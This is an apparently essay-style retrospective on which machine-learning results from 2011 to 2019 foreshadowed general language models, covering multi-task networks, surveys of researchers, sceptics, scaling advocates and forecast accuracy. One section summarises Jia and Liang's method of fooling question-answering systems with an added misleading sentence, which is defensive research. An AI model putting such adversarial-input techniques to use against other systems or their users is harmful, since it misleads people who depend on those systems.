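Other researchers did train one network on many tasks. In *One Model To Learn Them All*, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) at Google trained a network on eight at once: recognizing speech, naming objects in ImageNet photographs, writing captions, working out the grammar of sentences, and four kinds of translation. Small separate parts converted pictures, sound and text into a common form, and the tasks shared the rest of the network. A marker such as "To-English" specified the kind of output.

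The network fits the definition of generality better than the Atari player does, but it did none of the reported tasks especially well. Its five best guesses included the right ImageNet label 86 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the best systems and 85 percent for AlexNet five years earlier. Its BLEU score for English-to-French translation was 30.5, compared with 40.5 for the best system. Kaiser and colleagues had done little tuning and expected the gap to shrink.

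They also compared joint training with training the same design on each task alone. With joint training, accuracy fell from 67 to 66 percent on ImageNet and rose from 71 to 72 percent on German translation, so the tasks hardly interfered with one another. Tasks with little data improved, with the share of correct word pieces in speech recognition rising from 23 to 41 percent and the share of sentences with a completely correct grammatical analysis rising from 11.7 to 14.5 percent.

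The most surprising result was that adding only ImageNet to the training raised that last figure to 12.7 percent, although photographs have nothing obvious to do with grammar. Kaiser and colleagues suggested that the two tasks share some basic computations. But one point is a small gain, and the comparison was uneven because the joint network had 240 specialized blocks in each of two layers, while the single-task networks had 60. The main experiments also covered only tasks the network had trained on. They showed that one network can learn varied skills, as Google's translation network had shown for languages, but not that it could learn a new one afterward.

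### Ten tasks posed as questions

*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) came closer. Its benchmark, decaNLP, turned ten language tasks into questions about a text, such as "What is the translation from English to German?" One network with no task-specific parts answered all of them. The table compares it with networks of the same design, each trained on one task. The measures differ, but all run from 0 to 100.

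| Task | Trained separately | Trained on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 75.5 | 74.3 |
| English to German | 25.5 | 13.7 |
| Summaries of news articles | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| Entailment | 72.8 | 69.2 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 88.1 | 86.4 |
| Who did what to whom | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| Finding relations of kinds not seen in training | 15.6 | 34.7 |
| Tracking requests in restaurant bookings | 84.4 | 84.1 |
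| Turning questions into database queries | 72.6 | 58.7 |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 52.4 | 48.4 |

Joint training nearly halved the network's translation score and lowered its score on database queries by 14 points. It helped most on the task that tests unfamiliar questions, where a network trains on some kinds of relation, such as who wrote a book, and then has to find others, such as who illustrated it. The best of several designs trained on that task alone scored only 20.0, so practice on other tasks seems to have helped with new kinds of question.

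McCann and colleagues also tested how well the training transferred to other data and tasks. Without more training, the network got 62 percent right on a different entailment dataset, where guessing among three labels would get about a third. It classified 82.1 percent of Amazon reviews and 80.8 percent of Yelp reviews correctly, having seen labels only for film reviews. It did almost as well when the question offered "happy" and "angry" as answers instead of "positive" and "negative". Training on the ten tasks also gave the network a better start in learning English-to-Czech translation and named-entity recognition.

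A forecaster should have counted decaNLP as a modest sign. But most of its zero-shot tests closely resembled tasks in its training set, which had almost 1.9 million labelled examples. In the same month, GPT-1 did about as well on film-review sentences before it had seen any labels. The tests differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but GPT-1's method had much better prospects because a language model needed only more text, while extending decaNLP to an eleventh task required another labelled dataset. For GPT-2, OpenAI then kept the idea of putting the task into words but dropped the labels.

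### Reading systems that one sentence could fool

Some results of these years misled in the other direction. By 2017, the best program on SQuAD, a test of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, had an F1 score of 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested the effect of adding one misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph.

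A leading system was asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and it correctly answered "John Elway" from a paragraph saying that he won the game at that age. After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered "Jeff Dean". To make such sentences, a program changed names, numbers and other important words in the question, invented an answer of the right type and combined them into a statement. Online workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. For each question, the researchers used whichever of up to five sentences produced the worst answer.

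Adding a misleading sentence to each passage lowered the average F1 score of sixteen published question-answering systems from 75.4 to 36.4. When the added sentence was chosen at random, the systems still averaged only about 47, while people's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2. In 97 percent of their failures, four of the systems took their answer from the added sentence. Adding nonsensical ten-word strings, chosen to confuse a particular system, lowered the average of those four to 6.7.

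Retraining one system on paragraphs with added sentences didn't solve the problem. Its score on such paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but dropped to 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few names that often appeared as false answers in training.

These experiments showed that a high SQuAD score was weak evidence of understanding. In SQuAD, the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph, so a program can answer many questions by choosing the phrase whose surroundings best match the question. All sixteen systems came out before ELMo and GPT-1 and were trained for this one task, so they would probably have had this weakness whether or not a more general kind of system was about to appear. Their results therefore did not show that neural networks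 could only ever match words.

In mid-2017, after the sentiment neuron, our forecaster put the chance of something like GPT-3 by 2020 at 27 percent. If she thought such failures were 30 percent likely if it was coming and 90 percent likely if it wasn't, she would have cut her estimate to 11 percent. Replacing the 30 percent with a fairer 85 percent would have left her estimate at about 26 percent.

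### Pictures moved by a few pixels

Jia and Liang noted that reading systems did not respond to changes that altered the meaning of a sentence, while image classifiers responded to noise too faint for a person to see. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) found that more ordinary changes, slight shifts or rescalings of a picture, could drastically change a network's answer.

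This was surprising because the networks slide the same filters over the whole picture, which should make an object's position unimportant. But many layers keep results from only some positions, such as every second one. When the picture moves by a pixel, a thin edge that was on a kept position may fall between two kept positions, so later layers receive different numbers. According to Azulay and Weiss, training on shifted copies taught networks to ignore such shifts only in pictures very similar to typical training images.

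The study was good evidence that image networks were unreliable and did not recognize objects the way people do. It was much weaker evidence against generality. Features from such networks had already transferred to many other image tasks, and a representation can be useful for many tasks and still fail on particular pictures.

### Ideas that came back

Several of the promising results were on the right track but lacked a pretrained language model. In Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, who had worked on Universe's browser tasks at OpenAI, called the years of reinforcement learning on games a misstep and his own web agents far too early. A program that presses keys at random almost never completes a task on a website, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. Karpathy said today's computer-using agents work because developers build them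 on top of a language model.

This is one participant's recollection in hindsight, but the early evidence supports part of it. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), DQN did badly on Atari games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where long stretches of play bring no points. Universe's agents had the same trouble with browser tasks in 2016. Pretraining gives a model rough information about what a booking form is for, so its first attempts succeed often enough for it to learn from the rewards. Reinforcement learning has since become a standard way to train language models further.

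From 2021, researchers also returned to training on many tasks. They fine-tuned large pretrained language models on dozens of labelled tasks written as instructions, a method called *instruction tuning*. The models got better at following instructions for tasks not in the fine-tuning data. McCann and colleagues had tried something similar with ten tasks, but the newer models had already learned a great deal from ordinary text.

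OpenAI's goal for Universe was for agents to build up knowledge of the world and reuse it in new tasks. OpenAI was right that agents lacked this ability, but expected them to gain the knowledge by trial and error in games and on websites. Learning much of it from what people had already written turned out to be far more efficient, though a forecaster could not have known in 2016 that pretraining on text had to come first.

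## Who recognized the signs at the time, and who did not

Our forecaster is fictional, but real people judged the same results, and some wrote down what they expected. A dated forecast is better evidence of what someone thought than their later memory of it.

### What researchers expected in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied.

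The survey covered 32 tasks, and at least 24 people answered each question. The translation task required matching someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled as a translator, on most kinds of text and in the major languages. The essay had to earn high grades in a high-school history class and get past plagiarism detectors. People answered some questions with the year in which the chance of success would reach a given level, and others with the chance of success within a given number of years. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which the average curve reached 50 percent.

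| Task | Expected year |
|---|---|
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store worker | 2022 |
| Translating as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 |
| Writing Python code for a simple job such as sorting a list | 2024 |
| Writing a high-school history essay | 2026 |
| Writing a *New York Times* best-seller | 2049 |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a student mathematics contest | 2050 |
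| Routinely proving new theorems good enough for top journals | 2059 |

Nobody has run most of these tests exactly as worded, so the dates when programs passed them are rough. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could already write a decent history essay, so the researchers' date for that was about three years too late. GPT-3 was writing mostly working JavaScript tutorials in 2020, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, four years before the researchers' date for simple Python code. The translation date looks about right. The laundry date was too early, since no robot could keep up with a store worker in 2022, and the mathematics dates were decades too late. The researchers also got the order wrong, expecting a machine to fold shirts before it could write an essay.

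Researchers were not asked whether the same program would translate, write the essay and write the code, so they could have dated every task correctly without having any view on generality. Their answers also depended heavily on wording. On average, they gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When the question was about every occupation instead, the figure was 122 years.

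*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a second survey, conducted in late 2019, several months after GPT-2 came out. Researchers gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060. Among those who had also taken part in the earlier survey, that date moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was so small that the change could be chance. They did predict earlier dates than before for several nearer milestones. GPT-2 evidently hadn't persuaded most of the field that general systems were close.

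### The case against deep learning in January 2018

The psychologist Gary Marcus made the best-known skeptical case. His paper *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) listed ten problems with deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, and suggested that the method "may well be approaching a wall".

His central argument goes back to an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, with one unit for each digit, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could copy some even numbers they had never seen, but when he gave them 15, they produced 14. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the output unit for the last digit had never needed to switch on. A person who sees 2 become 2 and 12 become 12 expects 15 to become 15. Adding more units or layers didn't help.

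Marcus concluded that networks fill in the gaps between their training examples but fail outside the range those examples cover. He thought modern networks had the same weakness, and much of the evidence supported him. Programs that had mastered Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle up or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Jia and Liang had fooled sixteen reading systems with one extra sentence. Other researchers had found that recurrent networks did well when the test resembled the training data and failed badly when they had to combine familiar parts in new ways.

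This matters most for language, because people constantly produce sentences that nobody has said before. If you hear that John pilked a football to Mary, you know that he could also have pilked Mary the football. People can also learn a concept from a definition. Marcus invented the word "schmister" for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, and readers can immediately say whether they have one. Deep learning had no way to learn from a definition, and usually needed thousands of examples or more. It also could not answer questions that depend on ordinary knowledge, such as whether sticking a pin in a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

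Marcus wanted to keep deep learning and combine it with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, since a rule such as "copy the input" works for any number. He also considered networks that learn without labels, for example by predicting the next frame of a film, but saw no progress there toward open-ended inference.

Most of this was right in January 2018. Our forecaster, whose estimate was then 27 percent, could have accepted nearly all of Marcus's facts without lowering it much, because most of the failures came from networks trained on one task or one game. Marcus didn't discuss the sentiment neuron, which had been reported nine months earlier. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried deep learning on questions like the one about the carrot. Within six months, Trinh and Le had used language models to answer pronoun puzzles that need similar knowledge, with modest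 success.

Marcus's argument also had a gap, which he came close to noticing. If networks fail outside the range of their training data, one remedy is to make that range enormous. He acknowledged that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other method. He also discussed widening the range by altering existing examples, but thought this more useful for images than for language. A year later, GPT-2 was trained on web pages that covered so many subjects and kinds of writing that far fewer requests fell outside the range. A model might still fail at something unlike anything on the web, so this doesn't refute Marcus, but it does mean that a network could become useful for many tasks before anyone solved the problem he described.

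Some of the field's leading figures shared his doubts. He quoted François Chollet of Google, who wrote in December 2017 that deep learning had reached diminishing returns on most of the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech. He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped develop the standard algorithm for training neural networks but told Axios in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of it. Hinton worried that it needed labelled data, but language models would soon learn without such labels. In a 2018 lecture quoted by Fortune (2026), Hinton said that language systems work much better when people build in no linguistic knowledge, because the systems learn it themselves.

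### The Bitter Lesson

In March 2019, a month after GPT-2 appeared, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay that people now often cite as a forecast of what followed. Sutton (2019) argued that researchers keep making the mistake of building their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off. Eventually somebody does better with a general method that uses much more computing power, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. In his view, search and learning benefit most.

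His evidence came from four fields. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods had beaten programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract as early as the 1970s. In vision, networks that learned their own features had replaced hand-designed ones.

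Sutton mentioned no neural language model. All his examples were familiar by 2019, and the pattern he described implied no timeline, so a reader who fully agreed with him still couldn't say whether a general system would arrive in 2020 or 2050. His essay was a good reason to bet against hand-built knowledge and to take GPT-2 more seriously than its scores seemed to justify. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019).

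Sutton doesn't regard language models as proof that he was right. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, describes him as sceptical of these models. In Patel's paraphrase, Sutton objects that a system that could learn as people do would not need so much data or so many specially built practice tasks.

### What people at OpenAI had seen

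Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked at OpenAI in those years. He told Patel that he had reached a similar conclusion before Sutton did, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He wrote it before GPT-2, but the exact date is unclear. He dates it to 2017 but also says GPT-1 had just come out, which would make it June 2018 or later.

Amodei recalls that the document covered AI in general, including robotics and games, and argued that clever new techniques matter very little. It named seven things that do matter: computing power, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable. Amodei still holds this view and now applies it to reinforcement learning too.

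Amodei described how he came to this view in an earlier interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023). His first job in AI was at Baidu, where his group had plenty of data and graphics cards and was told to build the best speech recognizer it could. He tried adding layers, training for longer and adding data, and saw the same steady improvement each time. He called this beginner's luck, because an academic researcher would have had to invent something new instead of adjusting an existing model. At first he assumed the pattern was peculiar to speech. Shortly before OpenAI began, Ilya Sutskever told him that the models "just want to learn", and over the next few years Amodei saw the pattern again in robotics and in the video game Dota. GPT-1 convinced him that it held for language too, because a network trained only to predict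 text needed just a little fine-tuning to do other tasks.

These are recollections, from 2023 and 2026, by a man whose company depends on the idea. Statements from 2017 to 2019 partly support them. OpenAI made related claims in its 2017 post on the sentiment neuron and its 2018 post on computing power. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Sutskever said in the summer of 2019, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." None of these statements included a forecast of what a larger model would be able to do.

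An outsider could have read Baidu's published error curves and the papers on GPT-1 and GPT-2. Amodei had also seen unpublished experiments in several fields and could try the models himself. He told Patel that OpenAI had measured how well its models predicted kinds of text they hadn't trained on. GPT-1, which was trained on novels, did not generalize well, and the team saw real generalization only after switching to web pages for GPT-2. Readers outside OpenAI had no systematic account of this until Kaplan and colleagues published one in January 2020. Amodei also remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression that nobody had trained it to do.

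Even with all this, Amodei says he was unsure in 2019 and gave the idea about even odds. Our forecaster was at 62 percent after GPT-2, but she was predicting only something like GPT-3, and he seems to have meant something much bigger. He also told Patel that GPT-3 seemed to have captured the essence of language already, so he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would help more than making models still larger, but larger models kept improving for longer than he had expected.

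### How people received GPT-3

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 without a blog post or publicity campaign. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) describes the consensus at the time as disappointment that a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 brought only moderate gains. Half a year later, the paper had won a Best Paper award, and researchers were explaining that they had expected the result all along. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who passionately supports scaling, wrote both this account and *The Scaling Hypothesis*, so his picture of the doubters may be unfair.

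The disappointment was more reasonable than Branwen makes it sound. Other systems beat GPT-3 on most of the tests in the paper. Branwen himself wrote that nothing in the standard scores would lead a reader to expect the jokes and programming tutorials he got from the model. People were more impressed once OpenAI let some of them try GPT-3 that summer, so they changed their minds largely because of evidence that readers of the paper didn't have in May.

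*The Scaling Hypothesis* argued that, given GPT-3's success, people should expect much more from larger models. Branwen pointed out that GPT-3's error was still falling along the predicted curve, and that training it had taken only about twice as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero and had cost perhaps 5 million dollars. He also listed results from other fields in which scale had removed a weakness. For example, programs trained on hundreds of levels of a video game did badly on new levels, while programs trained on thousands began to do better.

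He also explained why a small improvement in prediction could matter a lot. He gave rough figures for a model's uncertainty about each character of text, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. A model that has learned nothing starts at 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense, and the figure for people is about 0.7.

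The last reductions in a language model's prediction error are the hardest to achieve and the most valuable. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream," a model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random adds one bit of error. Any reader would notice the mistake, but spread over the sentence's 73 characters, it raises the average error by only about 0.014 bits per character. Keeping track of who is alive in a story, or of what happens to ice cream in a freezer, affects the average even less. A model that is still improving slowly may therefore be learning the things that people care about.

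Branwen admitted that this argument had never convinced him before GPT-3, because learning such rare things might have required more text than exists, or models far too big to build. The best-known statement of the case for scaling was therefore written in response to GPT-3 and did not predict it.

In December 2020, Branwen wrote that nobody was on record as correctly predicting the specific abilities of GPT-2 or GPT-3. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos came closest in 2019, when they projected the size a model would need to reach a certain level of error, but they did not predict what such a model could do.

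### Whether the believers had read the signs

Branwen named a few people who had expected something like this, including Sutskever, Amodei and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec made his forecast in 1998, before any of the signs from 2012 to 2019. He compared the falling price of computing with the power of the human brain and concluded that affordable machines would match it in the 2020s. A list like this also leaves out everyone who believed just as firmly in an approach that failed.

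People could believe in neural networks, or see the evidence first-hand, without expecting GPT-3. Hinton had believed in them for decades and still had serious doubts in 2017. Andrej Karpathy studied text-predicting networks closely in 2015, but then worked at OpenAI on reinforcement-learning web agents, which he later judged far too early.

Starting beliefs strongly affected who expected GPT-3. By January 2020, the published results had moved our forecaster from 10 percent to 75, a 27-fold increase in her odds, from 1:9 to 3:1. Someone who judged every result as she did but started at 1 percent would have reached only about 21 percent, while someone who started at 50 percent would have reached 96. Of the three, only the person who started at 1 percent would not have expected GPT-3.

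Amodei's account is the clearest example of someone learning from results, though many of those results came from his own experiments. Prior beliefs also affected who produced the evidence. *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out that Google and DeepMind had the money and hardware to build GPT-3 first. In Branwen's view, they didn't because DeepMind thought it still had to find the right algorithms and Google preferred projects it could soon put to use. If a few people at OpenAI hadn't already thought a huge language model would work, some of the strongest signs might have appeared years later.

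### Whether forecasters have improved

Forecasters now have many more results to learn from and make more precise predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

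| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
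| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, and still far too low.

Forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems. It seems right to Todd, although formal validation could take several years. He had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". The researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected AI to do routine mathematical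 research in 2059. The two surveys asked different questions, but expectations about mathematics seem to have changed very little despite eight years of progress.

Todd's scoring probably makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they were. He published it in October 2026, when many of the forecasts had until December to come true, so a forecast could already have proved too low but not yet too high. His own estimate of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high. Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on employment and economic output by now. The misses on the tests are too large for timing to explain, but they are not independent, because underestimating the general pace of progress would produce all of them.

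The boldest forecasters instead expected progress to be faster than it was. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had reached about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they raised the figure to about 75 percent in July. Todd puts it between 70 and 90 percent, which still makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts he looked at.

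Todd traced his errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test as a small step, when it was a doubling, and two more would bring the score to 16 percent. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. The researchers who answered the 2016 survey had to wait years to find out how wrong they were, and few of them had given a number for anything like GPT-3.

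## Which signs could have been recognized, and when

The people who read these results disagreed about which of them mattered, partly because they looked for different things. A forecaster can instead ask the same five questions about every result:

- Was the ability absent from the training goal? A network that translates after training on translations shows only that the training worked.
- How little work did each new task need? A new task might require another labelled dataset and another design, or only a sentence in a prompt.
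- How different were the tasks?
- Did results improve with size and data?
- Did they survive simple baselines, such as counting words or using an untrained network?

The first seven results in the table pointed toward GPT-3, some only weakly. The last six looked more general than they were. Variety in the table covers all the tasks in a result, even if a separate network did each one.

| Result | Absent from the training goal? | Little work per task? | Varied tasks? | Better with size and data? | Survived simple baselines? |
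|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, 2011–2014 | Yes: learned from nearby words | No: labels and a program for each task | Partly: several tasks, all about words | Yes: analogy scores rose with both | Partly: helped taggers, but word counts did as well on analogies |
| Image features, 2013–2014 | Partly: learned to name objects, then did other recognition | Partly: some labels and a linear classifier | No: all recognition in pictures | Partly: a deeper network helped | Yes: beat general-purpose measurements |
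| Google's translation network, 2016 | Partly: new language pair, familiar task | Yes: a marker in the input | No: only translation | Partly: a larger network lost less accuracy | No: translating through English worked better |
| Sentiment neuron, 2017 | Yes: learned to predict the next byte | Partly: a few labels and a linear classifier | No: strong only on reviews | Not reported for sentiment | Partly: beat phrase counts on IMDB, lost on Yelp |
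| Baidu's error curves, 2017 | No: measured the trained task | No: a new network for each field | Yes: text, speech and pictures | Yes: error followed a power law | Does not apply |
| GPT-1 and BERT, 2018 | Yes: learned to predict words | Partly: labels and one new layer | Partly: many tasks, all in English | Yes: larger BERTs did better | Yes: GPT-1 beat the same network without pretraining |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Yes: learned to continue web pages | Yes: a hint or examples in the prompt | Yes: translation, summaries, questions | Mostly: gains shrank on LAMBADA | Partly: summaries barely beat random sentences |
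| Atari player, 2013 | No: learned from each game's score | No: new training for each game | Partly: seven games | Not reported | Partly: beat earlier methods, but simple features may do as well |
| Skip-thought vectors, 2015 | Yes: learned to produce neighbouring sentences | Partly: labels and a linear model | Partly: eight tasks about sentences | Not reported | No: untrained networks did as well |
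| Universe, 2016 | No: learned from rewards or recordings | No: agents started again each time | Yes: games and websites | Not reported | Not reported |
| Google's eight-task network, 2017 | No: had labels for all eight | No: another labelled dataset | Yes: speech, pictures and text | Not reported for size | Partly: about level with single-task networks on large tasks |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | No: learned to win each game | No: a new network for each game | Partly: three board games | Not reported for size | Yes: beat champion programs |
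| decaNLP, 2018 | No: had labels for all ten tasks | Partly: related tasks needed only a question | Partly: ten tasks, all in language | Not reported | No: single-task networks won on seven |

The table omits the experiments showing that one sentence could fool reading systems and that classifiers failed on shifted pictures. They exposed faults in existing systems, so there was no new ability to rate.

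### Which questions separate the two groups

The two groups differ most on whether the ability was absent from the training goal. Six of the seven leading results get at least a "partly", the exception being Baidu's curves, which measured only the trained task. Five of the six misleading results get a "no", all but skip-thought vectors. When a network does only what its labels or rewards taught it, its success is evidence about the training method.

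The amount of work per task separates the groups less well, but it fell as the leading results progressed, from a program for each task to a few words in a prompt. Radford and colleagues used this point in the GPT-2 paper to argue against training on many labelled tasks. For a system learning how to do new tasks in general, each labelled dataset is only one example. Systems of the time needed hundreds to thousands of examples to generalize well, and the two most ambitious attempts had used 10 and 17 datasets. Building hundreds more by hand would have been very difficult.

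The variety of tasks a system handles doesn't separate the groups. Google's eight-task network handled speech, pictures and text, a wider range than GPT-2's. A method can also cover more tasks by learning each one separately, as DQN did with Atari games.

Improvement with size and data may be a weaker test than it looks. Most of the leading results showed it and none of the misleading ones did, but as far as the table shows, none of the misleading papers reported a test of network size, so the difference may only reflect what researchers chose to measure. Silver and colleagues did find that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than its opponents, but that made it better at a game it already played. If a paper doesn't report how performance changes with size and data, that is a reason to ask for the measurement, but it is little evidence either way about generality.

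Simple baselines don't separate the groups either. AlphaZero beat champion programs, while GPT-2's summaries hardly beat sentences picked at random. Baselines are more useful for judging how much a particular result should count. Linzen found that accuracy on common capitals fell from 90 to 53 percent when he reversed the questions, even though each country has only one capital. That was a good reason to distrust the analogy test, but *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) cites later work that found consistent directions in the vectors for relations between words, beyond what the words' similarity could explain.

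### The baseline that skip-thought vectors failed

Skip-thought vectors are the difficult case because a reader in 2015 who asked only the first three questions would have rated them at least as highly as the image features.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested how much of the sentence vectors' performance came from training on sentences. They combined existing word vectors using networks with random, untrained weights, and trained only a linear classifier on the output. In the simplest version, they multiplied each word's vector by a table of random numbers and pooled the results into one long list of numbers for the sentence. Over ten tasks, the best random method for each task averaged 0.4 points higher than skip-thought vectors, which had taken about a month to train.

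The comparison was somewhat unfair because skip-thought used older word vectors and might have done much better with newer ones. Still, Wieting and Kiela concluded that such systems got most of their power from good word vectors. GloVe vectors were available by 2014, so someone could have run a similar test as soon as the skip-thought paper appeared. It would have shown that the word vectors accounted for much of what looked like a new sign of general ability.

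### Questions chosen with the answer in view

All five questions come from people who already know about GPT-3 and how it worked. A forecaster in 2014 might instead have asked whether a program could act in an environment and learn from its mistakes, and the Atari-playing program would have ranked first by that measure.

Generality includes doing tasks that nobody trained a system for, so asking whether an ability was absent from the training goal comes close to asking for a small amount of generality. This makes the best question a sensible one, but its success in the table is less impressive than it looks. The ratings also depend on judgement, especially the many entries marked "partly". The sentiment neuron, GPT-1 and GPT-2 came from overlapping teams using the same basic method, so they are not fully independent examples. Only results published after the questions are fixed can test them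 properly.

### Adding up signs that share a cause

Even a forecaster who rates every result sensibly can go wrong in combining them. The following numbers are an illustration and don't estimate anything real. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that generality is coming, or odds of 1 to 19. She then sees three signs. The first two are each twice as likely if generality is coming, and the third is three times as likely. If they are independent, she can multiply:

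1/19 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 12/19

Odds of 12 to 19 are a probability of about 39 percent.

Now suppose all three signs depend on whether pretraining works well. She thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it does if generality is coming and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. The first two signs each have a 65 percent chance of appearing if pretraining works well and a 15 percent chance otherwise. For either of them,

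chance if generality is coming = 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.60

chance if it isn't = 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.30

so each sign on its own is still twice as likely if generality is coming. The third sign can appear only if pretraining works well, which makes it three times as likely, because 0.9 is three times 0.3. But once she has seen the third sign, she knows that pretraining works well, and the first two have nothing to add. The ratio for all three together is 3 instead of 12, and her estimate is 14 percent instead of 39.

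Real signs usually share some but not all of their causes. If the three signs together had a ratio of 6, for example, she would end at 24 percent.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term *correlation neglect* for the mistake of treating related evidence as independent, and cites several experiments in which people made it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) explains the mistake with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Checking a different newspaper would help, but not much if both papers took the story from the same news agency.

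A forecaster who ignores failures will also overestimate. Suppose two other results, independent of the first three, counted against generality, with ratios of 1/2 and 2/3. Together they divide her odds by 3. If the three good signs were independent, her estimate would fall from 39 to 17 percent. If they shared a cause, it would fall from 14 percent to 5, where she started. She may also miss some failures, because researchers often don't publish experiments that didn't work.

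The same problem affects our original forecaster's running estimates, which started at 10 percent and reached 62 percent after GPT-2. She allowed for some overlap, but the word vectors, the sentiment neuron and GPT-1 also share a cause, which is that a network can learn a great deal from ordinary text without labels. A rough correction is to replace each ratio with its square root, so that two equally strong signs count as one. This lowers her estimate after GPT-2 to about 30 percent. The ranges below run from the corrected figure to the original.

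### What was reasonable to believe at each date

**End of 2013 (12 to 14 percent).** It was reasonable to believe that a network could learn a representation once and reuse it for several similar tasks. Nobody had evidence that one trained network could do very different things. The Atari paper was the most likely to mislead, but someone could have corrected that impression with a small experiment, testing a trained network on the built-in variations of its game. Farebrother and colleagues published that test five years later.

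**End of 2014 (14 to 18 percent).** Razavian and colleagues had concluded that networks like theirs should be the primary candidate for essentially any visual recognition task. The forecast was bold, but it stayed within what they had tested, and it was right. The evidence did not yet show that such networks had learned to see in a general way. A useful experiment would have compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch as the number of labelled pictures grew, to find where pretraining stopped helping. Kaiming He and colleagues made this comparison for object detection in 2018. One of their detectors scored 50.9 on COCO without any outside data, matching the top entries in the 2017 contest, which had used ImageNet.

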